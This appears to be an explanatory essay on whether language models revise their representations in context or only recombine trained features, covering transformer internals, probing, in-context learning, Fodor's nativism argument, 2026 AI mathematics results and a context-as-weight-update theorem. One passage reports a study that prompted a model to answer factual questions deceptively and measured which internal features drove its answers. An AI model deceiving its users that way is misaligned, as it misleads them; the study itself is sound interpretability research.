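# Whether language models can revise their own learned representations or only recompute within them

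## What stays fixed and what changes when a model reads a prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its developers train it by running it on an enormous body of writing and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. When somebody types a question after training ends, the network uses those weights to compute its answer without changing them.

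Even so, a trained model can use an invented word correctly after reading one definition of it. It can also write out half a calculation, add "wait, that's wrong", and arrive at a different result. Researchers disagree about whether the model has revised its representations in such cases. On the fixed-base view, context and written reasoning only select and combine features and procedures that were learned in training and stored in the weights. On the revision view, context can change what a concept is for the model, and so alter later computation. Both sides agree on how the model works mechanically, and much of their disagreement is about which part of the mechanism the word "representation" refers to.

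### One word on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The word "apple" is common enough to be a single token. The model then looks up each token in a table with one row for each entry in its vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The table is part of the model's weights, so "apple" starts from the same row in every prompt, whether it means the fruit or is a lowercase reference to the phone company.

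From here on the numbers depend on the prompt. Numbers that a model computes for a particular input are its activations, and they are new for every token and every context. The embedding becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these as parallel processing streams, one per position. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, layer $\ell$ updates the stream $h$ in two steps:

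$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The formula leaves out a rescaling operation. Every $h$ is an activation, and the functions $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ contain the weights. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the stream and never overwrites it. At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, so a layer can cancel earlier content only by adding its opposite.

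Attention, the first of the two steps, moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "apple" with the keys of the tokens before it and converts the matches into proportions that sum to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)$$

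Those proportions set how much of each earlier token's value the head adds, through a fourth learned matrix, to the stream at "apple". The four matrices are weights, but the pattern $A$ is an activation, so the same fixed matrices can route information differently in different prompts. A head may carry something about fruit into the "apple" position after "orchard" and something else after "stock price".

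The MLP, or feed-forward layer, then works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The learned matrix $W_1$ maps the stream $h$ into a larger space, a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on the result, and the learned matrix $W_2$ maps it back. Barez and colleagues associate these layers with recalling facts and transforming features. The matrices and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ are also weights, and the values that pass through them are activations.

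After the last layer, another learned matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that an attention head reads only from the current position and earlier ones. Later text therefore cannot change the activations at an earlier word. If a prompt mentions an apple and then redefines "apple" as a kind of boat, the activations at the first "apple" stay the same. The new definition affects later occurrences of the word and other later tokens that draw on the definition. Any revision a transformer makes within a context consists of computing new vectors at later positions.

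### Learning from the prompt, and from its own writing

In-context learning is doing a task better because of material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The standard small example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention-head types that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the sequence A B C A B, an early head writes some information about the previous token at each position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a later head uses that information to attend to C and raises the probability of C as the next token. According to Barez and colleagues, the two heads suffice for this behaviour in a two-layer model built from attention alone, and removing the later heads damages in-context learning in that model; in larger models the mechanism is more spread out.

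The copying rule is stored in the weights, while the fact that C follows B comes only from the prompt. This example is consistent with both views, so deciding between them requires harder examples.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of giving a model information. In one, the model is trained on twenty facts one after another and then asked questions without being shown the facts, so any benefit must come from its changed weights. In the other, the original model's weights stay fixed and the relevant fact is placed in the prompt next to the question. Both methods might give a user the same correct answer, but if the fact is missing from the prompt the next day, only the retrained model has any chance of repeating that answer.

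Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer and then reads back, affects later computation as a prompt does, by adding to the context. Each token passes through the same stack of layers, and a result that first appears in a late layer can reach the early layers only through a written token. Writing "so the remainder is 4" makes the 4 available from the first layer onward. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that models trained for long reasoning use about the same effective depth per token as their base models, and that their gains come from longer contexts. Backtracking, in which the model questions or abandons a step or answer it has just given, also works through the context. The sentence "wait, that's wrong" enters the context like any other, and the model processes it with the same weights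 that produced it.

Some research systems change weights during use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates one matrix in the MLP blocks while the model is running. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and a way to test edits. The model's best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. The edits were made to the copy under test, while the copy doing the reasoning kept its weights throughout the session. Memory features that carry information from one conversation to the next don't require weight changes. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes such memory as a store outside the parameters, which the system has to retrieve from each time.

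### Tools for looking inside

Within a single context, a representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something. Researchers also use the word for the lasting tendency, stored in the model's weights, to produce such patterns. Many of the patterns they study are directions in activation space along which they can measure or change a property, such as factuality or confidence.

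The most common tool for reading activations is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from, say, true and false statements, and fits a simple classifier, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, that predicts the label from the activation vector $h$. If the classifier does well on new statements, the activations contain information about truth, or at least about something that correlates with truth in that data. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by learning the task itself instead of relying on what the model already represents. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. The difference is called selectivity. A probe's failure is hard to interpret because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect.

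Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of activations varies most, without needing labels. Researchers usually plot the first two. The plot can reveal shapes in the activations, but it can miss a shape that accounts for little of the variance. In *ICLR*, a paper on representations that form in context, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) linked the days of the week in a scrambled order and found the ordinary weekly circle in the first two components. The scrambled order was in the third and fourth, which a standard plot would have left out.

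Neither tool touches the computation. Three others do:

- Steering adds a direction to the activations, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, and checks whether the output moves as predicted.
- Patching replaces activations with those from another run, for instance one on a slightly different prompt, and measures how far the output changes.
- Ablation removes a component or a direction and looks for what breaks.

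Steering and ablation give evidence about causes, but both can mislead. A steering vector may push the output through a pathway the model does not normally use, and a direction that works on one task may fail on another. An ablation that changes nothing is also weak evidence, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

The most important distinction in this debate is between information that a researcher can decode from a model and information that the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, when the prompt told it to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features. They ranked these features by how closely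 each one lined up with an existing truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only two features were in the top sixteen on both lists.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers when sixteen were removed and 27 percent when fifty-four were. Removing an equal-sized set that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Removing the probe-only features did, however, have a large effect on the probe's own reading. So the probe was tracking something real, but much of what it tracked made little difference to the answer.

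This also happens with probes for things other than truth. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the broader category a word belongs to is linearly decodable in four models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions found this way often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects, where patching some middle-layer activations changed the predicted count even though probes could recover little about the count from them. A probe result alone therefore doesn't show whether a model uses the information.

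### What "revising a representation" could mean

The answer depends on whether "revising a representation" means changing the weights or changing the activations a word receives in context. Models in ordinary use never change their weights, with or without chain of thought, but they change activations constantly. "Bank", for example, gets different activations in a sentence about a river than in one about a mortgage, and neither side of the dispute denies this.

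Whether context can change what a model can do with a concept remains an open question. Park and colleagues give the example of telling a model that a company has announced a new product called strawberry. The activations at "strawberry" will certainly differ from those in a recipe, but that difference doesn't show whether the model can treat strawberry as a product wherever that becomes relevant, draw conclusions the announcement did not spell out, and ignore the fruit meaning when the two conflict. The fixed-base and revision views differ on this, and four tests bear on it. All four concern in-context representations, meaning structure in the activations that comes from the prompt and was not associated with those words in training.

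**Does the new structure cause behaviour?** Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation deployable for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if it can be decoded from the activations but plays no such role. A PCA plot can show clear structure in either case, so telling them apart requires patching, steering or ablation.

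**Can the model use the representation for a different task?** The induction circuit passes the causal test easily, but few people would say that it gives the model a new concept of B, since it only copies what came next. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "flexibly deployable" only if it works in contexts other than the one that produced it. For example, a model that has picked up the layout of an invented town by reading routes through it should be able to answer a question about the layout, as well as continue the route.

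It is easier to test whether a prompt can override training than whether it can take a model beyond training. A test of overriding sets the prompt against a strong association from training, as with the scrambled weekdays, and checks which one governs the output. Going beyond training is harder to test because, whatever a model builds in context, a defender of the fixed-base view can reply that training supplied the procedure for building it. In a sense this must be true, since the weights did all the computing. But if the reply applies to every possible result, no evidence can count against it. A fair test has to specify beforehand what would count as going beyond training, such as correct inferences that the prompt doesn't state and the trained meanings of the words don't support.

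Activations do not outlive their context unless someone stores them, so requiring a change to survive into the next conversation would rule out the revision view by definition. A more useful test is whether the structure is still available within the same context after a change of topic, or when the question arrives in another format. Early findings do not settle this. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that a model's task state can fade and then reactivate as the model reads through examples. This could be a lasting change that appears only when needed, or the model could be working out the task again from the prompt each time. Telling these apart takes an experiment that interferes with the earlier activations and checks whether the later ones still form.

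## The case that models only recombine what training gave them

The fixed-base view starts from the equations of the layers. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over the layer's hidden units:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = b_2 + \sum_i \sigma(r_i \cdot h + b_{1,i})\, c_i$$

Here $r_i$ is a row of the layer's first matrix, $W_1$, and $c_i$ is a column of its second, $W_2$. The row determines which patterns in the residual stream activate the unit, and the column is what the unit adds to the stream. Training fixes every row and column. A prompt changes only $h$, which determines the size of each term. It may activate a combination of units that were never active together in training, but it can't add a row or a column. An attention head's matrices likewise limit what the head can read from the residual stream and write to it.

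Suppose a prompt defines a "florp" as a boat that its owner sinks for the insurance money. On the fixed-base view, the model already has features for boats, sinking and fraud, and a procedure for attaching a description to a new name. The prompt selects and links these. The benchmark *CL-bench* (2026) similarly separates new knowledge from existing abilities. Its tasks require knowledge that appears only in the prompt, such as the rules of a fictional legal system, which the model must apply using reasoning abilities it already has. The best model at the time solved 23.7 percent of the tasks.

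### What the base consists of

The "fixed base" in this view can't be the vector space, although "base" sounds like a term from linear algebra. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the residual stream at each position is a list of 4,096 numbers. Any 4,096 linearly independent vectors can be combined to give every such list, including lists the model has never produced. If the fixed base were the vector space, the view would be true of every possible activation, even after retraining. If somebody trained the same architecture from scratch on only medical records, its activations would still be lists of 4,096 numbers.

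Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, presents a mathematical model of concept growth in which something can be new to an agent without being new to the space that contains its concepts. The distinctions the agent can draw span a subspace $C$ of that larger space. An experience $u$ leaves a residual, $u - \Pi_C u$, which is the part those distinctions can't express. For example, if the larger space is a plane and the agent has only the horizontal direction, the experience $(3,4)$ leaves $(0,4)$. The agent can add the vertical direction to its concepts if doing so reduces its errors by more than a fixed penalty. That direction was already in the plane, but the agent wasn't using it. Amornbunchornvej does not claim that language models maintain subspaces of this kind.

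So the fixed base has to mean the features and operations that the weights can use. A direction in the stream counts as a feature only if later layers respond to it in a way that fits what it stands for. Changing something downstream isn't enough, because $W_1$ usually has several times more rows than the stream has dimensions, so almost any added direction will do that.

A prompt might announce that a company has named its new product "strawberry". If the announcement shifts the activations at "strawberry" and later layers then treat the word like other product names, the model is using a feature it already had. Revision would require a direction that had no consistent role before the prompt, acquires one from the prompt, and then affects later computation in that role.

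### Recognising a task and learning one

Much of the evidence for the fixed-base view comes from prompts that show a few solved examples before the question. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes two ways a model can benefit from these examples. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and the labels, then solves it with what it learned in training. Movie reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are enough to indicate sentiment classification. The model can do well even if the prompt labels a rave review "negative", because it isn't relying on which label goes with which review. In task learning, the model learns how inputs map to labels from the examples, so the labels have to be correct.

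*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) explains how researchers change the labels in a prompt's examples to separate recognizing a familiar task from learning a new one. With correct labels, both abilities can contribute. Random labels keep the familiar label words but no longer match the inputs, so any success must come from recognition. Abstract labels have no prior connection to the inputs, so the model has to learn the task from the input-label pairs.

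A model that succeeds with abstract labels may still have learned very little. If it can already tell praise from complaint, it needs only one bit of information to work out which of two arbitrary symbols stands for each.

*Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) describes models prompted with $N$ noisy examples of a function $f$ that was unknown during training. The models can often predict $f(x_{N+1})$ with no change to their weights. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar result for agents that learn from rewards, whose performance improves as the context grows, even on tasks that differ drastically from the training tasks. Memorised tasks can't explain that improvement, so the weights must be running some learning process on the context.

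These results would refute the fixed-base view if it meant that models only recognise tasks they have seen. A better version of the view is that training gives the model a general procedure for fitting patterns, and the prompt supplies the data. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in-context learning this way, but adds that the new tasks must not be totally unrelated to those in training.

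This version predicts that a procedure learned from training data will work better on material that resembles the data, even when the task is new. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Illusion or Algorithm?* on Pythia, a family of open models. In one task, the prompt contained a random sequence of tokens and later repeated all but the last, which the model had to supply. The models could do this with sequences that were very unlikely to have occurred in training, but they did worse when the sequences used rarer tokens. A program with the rule "repeat whatever came next last time" would do equally well with any token. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

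In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a large set of experiments. In-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but it generalises poorly to unseen tasks, and its accuracy varies between formally similar tasks.

The fixed-base view predicts both findings, unlike the theory that models acquire clean new rules from the prompt. But the support is modest. The Pythia models are old and small, so rare tokens may have a weaker effect on current models. People are also worse at remembering strings of unfamiliar words, even though they can form new concepts.

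### Fodor's argument about human concepts

Philosophers had a version of this dispute about people long before language models existed. From 1975 on, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, reconstruct the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about it and test them against evidence.
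2. Learners can state hypotheses only in concepts they already have.
3. A primitive concept is one that no combination of other concepts expresses.
4. A hypothesis about a new primitive concept would therefore have to contain that very concept, so nobody can acquire it by testing hypotheses.

Suppose an experimenter calls some shapes "dax", and the hidden rule is that a dax is small or red. A learner who has SMALL, RED and OR can try combinations until one fits. The evidence changes how confident the learner is in each hypothesis, but every hypothesis was available from the start. The fixed-base argument follows the same reasoning, with learned features in place of innate concepts. In 2008 Fodor extended his argument to complex concepts, reasoning that one can't test whether daxes are the small-or-red things without already being able to think SMALL OR RED.

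Fodor's argument is too broad to support the fixed-base view because, as Rule and Piantadosi note, it also applies to training neural networks. The architecture determines which settings of the weights are possible, and training picks one of them. If picking from a predefined set never produces anything new, then training doesn't either, and training and prompting don't differ in this respect. Somebody who holds that training adds features and prompts do not needs a reason for the difference that Fodor doesn't provide.

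A possible reason comes from philosophical work on connectionism, the approach that models thinking with neural networks. Fodor assumed that the content of earlier representations must explain any new one. Training seems to be a counterexample. It adjusts huge numbers of weights slightly to reduce prediction error, and it can produce a feature for sarcasm, for example, without any explicit hypothesis about sarcasm. Someone who holds the fixed-base view could say that training creates features this way, while a prompt acts only through features that already have a meaning.

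The claim that models only recombine what training gave them could turn out to be false. Attention does arithmetic on vectors, and its equations don't guarantee that every pattern it produces gets its meaning from a feature learned in training.

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply to the charge of circularity with the example of a dancer who missed the class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant. She watches the others and builds up the sequence of eight moves in her head, correcting it as she goes. Eventually she realises that her only remaining mistake is a missing move just before the end. She is confident of that correction before she has put the full sequence together, so she has the evidence before she has the complex concept. Margolis and Laurence add that people can learn concepts without testing hypotheses, as when a logic student acquires the concept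 of a valid argument by hearing the definition in a lecture.

The obvious parallel for a language model is a definition in its prompt. The dancer and the student both build complex concepts from parts they already had, so someone who holds the fixed-base view can accept both cases. But they must then drop the word "only" from "only recombines", or at least defend it, because putting parts together in response to evidence is one way to learn a concept.

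Rule and Piantadosi distinguish three issues that Fodor's argument treats as one, including expressive power. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. If human minds are universal in this sense, they cannot gain expressive power, so learning must consist of something else.

However, real minds have limited memory, so learning can extend what they can express. A mind that can combine at most five symbols can't express a concept that takes six. But if it first names two groups of three symbols, it needs to combine only the two names. A language model can do the same in its chain of thought by naming an intermediate result and using the name later.

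Rule and Piantadosi also distinguish having no conceptual parts from having no parts at all. A text file, for example, is made of bits but not of smaller files. Similarly, an in-context representation in a language model that matches no mixture of known features may not be a new primitive, because it may still be a mixture of smaller parts that researchers haven't catalogued.

Finally, they treat the possession of a concept as a matter of degree. Let $T(c)$ be the information needed to specify a concept $c$, and $R(c)$ the information a learner must get from outside in order to represent it. The degree of possession is

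$$T(c) - R(c)$$

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor has to get nearly all of those bits from the typist. One with a button that prints the whole book needs almost none. One with nineteen unlabelled buttons that each print one chapter needs only the order of the chapters, or $\log_2 19! \approx 57$ bits. All three programs can display the book, so we learn very little about what a program contains from its ability to display it.

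Pointing out that a model's weights could have produced some representation given the right prompt is equally uninformative. It is more useful to ask how much of the information came from the prompt. The prompt supplied one bit for the two arbitrary sentiment labels, and it supplies far more for a fictional legal system. Even a large amount wouldn't settle the dispute, because a model might copy from a long prompt without building anything out of it.

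### Famous theorems as evidence

In 2026 models solved many problems that had defeated every known method, which one might not expect if they only recombine what they learned. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's result that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". In October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture says that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99 percent of a system of simple equations, finding one that satisfies just 1 percent is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a vast class of other problems that seem intractable.

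The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information redundantly so that a quick check can catch errors.

A result like this counts against the fixed-base view only if the model's weights did not change during the work. The public evidence on that is indirect. Aaronson reports that the October results apparently came from OpenAI's latest internal model, with no special system built around it. The model solved about 10 percent of roughly 4,000 problems, with a single attempt at each, and spent about three hours on each one it solved. That sounds like ordinary use with fixed weights, but it is not confirmation from OpenAI that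 the weights were fixed.

The Navier–Stokes case is less clear. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's timeline, according to which the agents took about 88 hours. The timeline he quotes has no information on whether anyone updated the weights during those hours.

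What the model had already learned is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using OpenAI's coding tool among others. In the statement Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI denies having seen the work and says Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If the training data included the central idea, we could learn little from the proof about what a model can do without being given that idea.

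The best evidence that a model with fixed weights can do research of this kind comes from a smaller set of results. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results it had found with an internal version of its Astra model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said the public version of Anthropic's Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Public models normally run with fixed weights, so unless Anthropic did something unusual, the work took place entirely in the context.

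It is harder to decide whether the models used a new concept. By the end of October Moshkovitz had studied the Unique Games proof with several colleagues, and the abstract for her talk describes its innovation as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a textbook example, and complexity theorists have used noise tests for decades. So the proof, which had looked alien at first, has recognisable parts, although nobody had previously combined them in a way that worked.

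In an earlier result that fits the same pattern, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* says that the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the tools already existed, although their use on this problem appeared to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told the magazine that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

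Holders of the fixed-base view can therefore reply that combination is enough to produce new results, and formal proof gives them a good argument. OpenAI released the Unique Games proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules and every new object is defined in terms of earlier ones. So the new code, however strange, can be defined in vocabulary that already existed.

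Human proofs pass the same check, so by this standard no mathematician has had a new concept either, which is Fodor's conclusion again. Informal versions of the reply have a similar weakness, because training sets are now so large that one can say of almost any idea that they probably contained something similar. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), Aaronson describes how GPT-5 suggested a function that solved a step in his own research. He allows that the training data may have included a similar construction, and adds that he would have called the idea clever if a student had proposed it.

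The 2026 results rule out the crude version of the fixed-base view, on which models can only retrieve solutions they have seen, but not the version in which training supplies general procedures and a large stock of parts. To keep that version testable, its proponents could list in advance the features a model uses on ordinary text, predict that any effective in-context structure will break down into those features, and check whether removing them removes the behaviour. They could also predict where performance will decline, as it did with the rare tokens. Alternatively, researchers could control what goes into the training data.

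### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of that last kind, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis offers this as a test of artificial general intelligence, but it is useful here because it limits in advance the ideas available to the model, so the model could not have read the answer.

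The two sides could still disagree about what a success showed. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces and a calculus for working in them. William Clifford had speculated in the 1870s that matter might be a kind of curvature in space. A defender of the fixed-base view could describe general relativity as a combination of these ideas. The two sides would therefore need to agree on what counts as success, such as deriving the correct field equations and explaining the then unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

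Rule and Piantadosi's proposed measure would give a more detailed result than pass or fail. They suggest that relativity may be "mildly anti-possessed" in people, who tend to think in terms of Newtonian space and time and so need more information to acquire the theory than the theory itself contains. Researchers could give the 1911 model larger and larger hints and record how much help it needed. A model that works out the theory from a remark about clocks and gravity has more of it available than one that needs to see half of the equations.

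Failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern model, so a model trained only on that text might fail simply because it was weak. The result would also depend on what happened after training. If the system kept updating its weights on its own derivations, the experiment would not test what context can do.

The experiment would be worth running on two copies of the model, with the same computing power and the same hints. One copy would work through the problem in its context with its weights fixed, while the other would also train on what it wrote. If only the second derived the theory, that would be strong evidence that changing the weights can do something that adding to the context cannot.

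## The case that context works like a change to the weights

The experiment with two copies of the 1911 model assumes that adding to a context and changing the weights are different operations. People who hold the revision view think the difference is smaller than it looks. They base their case partly on a philosophical theory of concepts and partly on an equation that converts a prompt into a change of weights.

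### Concepts as roles

Conceptual role semantics is a theory of meaning that Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and other philosophers developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It holds that a concept's identity depends on its relations to other concepts and to experience. These relations are what leads a thinker to apply the concept and what the thinker then infers. Somebody who has the concept of a widow will infer that a widow was once married. If somebody instead calls any woman who collects stamps a widow, and infers nothing about a marriage, they have a different concept under the same name.

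Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that models probably capture important parts of meaning, and that one finds out which parts by studying how a model's internal states relate to each other. This supports the revision view, because those relations vary with the prompt. After a prompt announces a product called strawberry, the model associates the word with prices and release dates instead of jam. On this theory a concept consists only of its connections, so the prompt has changed the concept even if the model already had features for prices and release dates.

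But this makes revision too easy. Fodor, whose argument about innate concepts resembles the fixed-base view, also attacked role theories in a 1992 book with Ernest Lepore. If every inference counts, hearing that the corner shop has run out of strawberries changes a customer's concept of a strawberry, and hardly any two people share a concept. Defenders usually answer that only some inferences matter, though they have not agreed on which ones, or that concepts can be more or less similar. The problem is worse for language models, since nearly any word slightly shifts the probabilities of later ones. It is also possible that the announcement gave "strawberry" a second sense, like the two senses of "apple", without changing the fruit concept.

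A further question is whose inferences these are. The weights determine a function $f(C, x)$ from a context $C$ and a later token $x$ to an output, and no prompt changes $f$. Fixing $C$ gives a function of the later text alone, $f(C, \cdot)$, which differs from prompt to prompt. The model's dispositions never change if "the model" means $f$, but they change with the context if it means $f(C, \cdot)$. Conceptual role semantics doesn't settle which meaning to use. The revision view would be much stronger, though, if $f(C, \cdot)$ turned out to be the function one gets by removing the prompt and altering the weights.

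### Moving the prompt into the weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google Research (2025) proved something close to the claim that context works like a change to the weights. They consider one transformer block, an attention layer followed by an MLP. Let $A(x)$ be the attention layer's output at token $x$ without the context, and $A(C,x)$ its output with the context. The difference $\Delta A = A(C,x) - A(x)$ is everything the context contributes at that token. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by the matrix $W$, so with the context it first computes $W A(C,x)$.

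Now remove the context. The MLP receives only $A(x)$, and the task is to find an altered matrix $W + \Delta W$ that gives the same result:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x), \quad\text{that is,}\quad \Delta W\, A(x) = W \Delta A$$

The following matrix does it, provided $A(x)$ is not zero:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W \Delta A)\, A(x)^T}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ confirms this. The product $A(x)^T A(x)$ equals $\lVert A(x) \rVert^2$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $W \Delta A$. Everything after $W$ then receives the same numbers as before, so the block's output is unchanged. The matrix $\Delta W$ is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

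Take the prompt that defined "florp", the boat sunk for insurance money, and suppose that the attention output has just two components. The first is 1 if the token is "florp" and the second is 1 if fraud is involved. Without the definition, $A(x) = (1,0)$ at "florp". With it, $A(C,x) = (1,1)$, so $\Delta A = (0,1)$. Let $W$ keep the first component and double the second:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

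The altered matrix without the prompt gives the same output as the original matrix with it, since $(W + \Delta W)(1,0) = W(1,1) = (1,2)$. The altered block treats "florp" as related to fraud even though it has never received the definition.

For another token, such as "embezzlement" with $A = (0,1)$, the same $\Delta W$ adds $(0,0)$, so the result is still $(0,2)$. Dherin and colleagues prove that the update has no effect on any input perpendicular to $A(x)$. This looks like an ideal revision because it changes what the model does with "florp" without changing what it does with "embezzlement".

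In real transformer blocks, the residual stream also carries the attention output around the MLP, so matching the MLP's input isn't enough. Dherin and colleagues therefore also add $\Delta A$ to the MLP's final bias, and they extend the proof to a stack of blocks. When they tested this on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs of the network with the context and the patched network without it agreed to about one part in a million.

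### A patch for each token

The theorem correctly shows that for every prompt and every token, some weight change has the prompt's effect on that token, but this change can depend on the token. For $f(C, \cdot)$ to be the function of a differently trained model, a single weight change would need to have the prompt's effect on every token, and in general no such change exists.

Two of the tokens above show why. At "florp" the patch must add $(0,2)$, and at "embezzlement" it must add nothing if the definition makes no difference there. Matrices are linear, so any matrix that meets both conditions adds $(0,2)$ to a third token with $A = (1,1)$. But attention isn't linear, so it might shift that third token by $(1,0)$ instead. The patch would then have to add $(1,0)$ there, and no single matrix can meet all three conditions.

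Even the favorable result for "embezzlement" depends on which matrix Dherin and colleagues chose. Any matrix whose first column is $(0,2)$ gives the right answer for "florp". A matrix that also has $(0,14)$ as its second column is still rank one and works equally well for "florp", but it changes the output for "embezzlement" from $(0,2)$ to $(0,16)$. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest such matrix, which they prove is unique. The choice is sensible, but nothing in the transformer makes it. When the definition is actually in the prompt, "embezzlement" gets whatever the attention heads retrieve at its own position.

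Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, write the update in a form that makes its generality easy to see. Let $f$ be the full input to the MLP without context and $g_i$ the full input with context at position $i$:

$$\Delta W_i = \frac{W (g_i - f) f^T}{\lVert f \rVert^2}$$

This works for any two vectors, as long as $f$ isn't zero. A prompt of random characters yields an update as exact as one from a careful definition. Computing the update requires first running attention over the prompt to get $g_i$. The bias correction shows this most plainly, because it adds back the vector that attention would have added.

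The equivalence between context and a weight change restates the forward pass. It would hold even in a model that learned nothing from its prompts, so by itself it isn't evidence that a model learns from them.

Published criticism has focused more on the theorem's scope than on this. Innocenti and Achour pointed out that the original result covered only the last token and the first block, and that its residual connection did not pass the block's own input to the MLP. They fixed both problems and confirmed the match in a five-layer transformer, but noted that their result still covers only one step of text generation. The current version of *Learning without training* handles stacked blocks and includes the missing input. It also concedes that no single fixed update exactly reproduces the effect of context in a general transformer.

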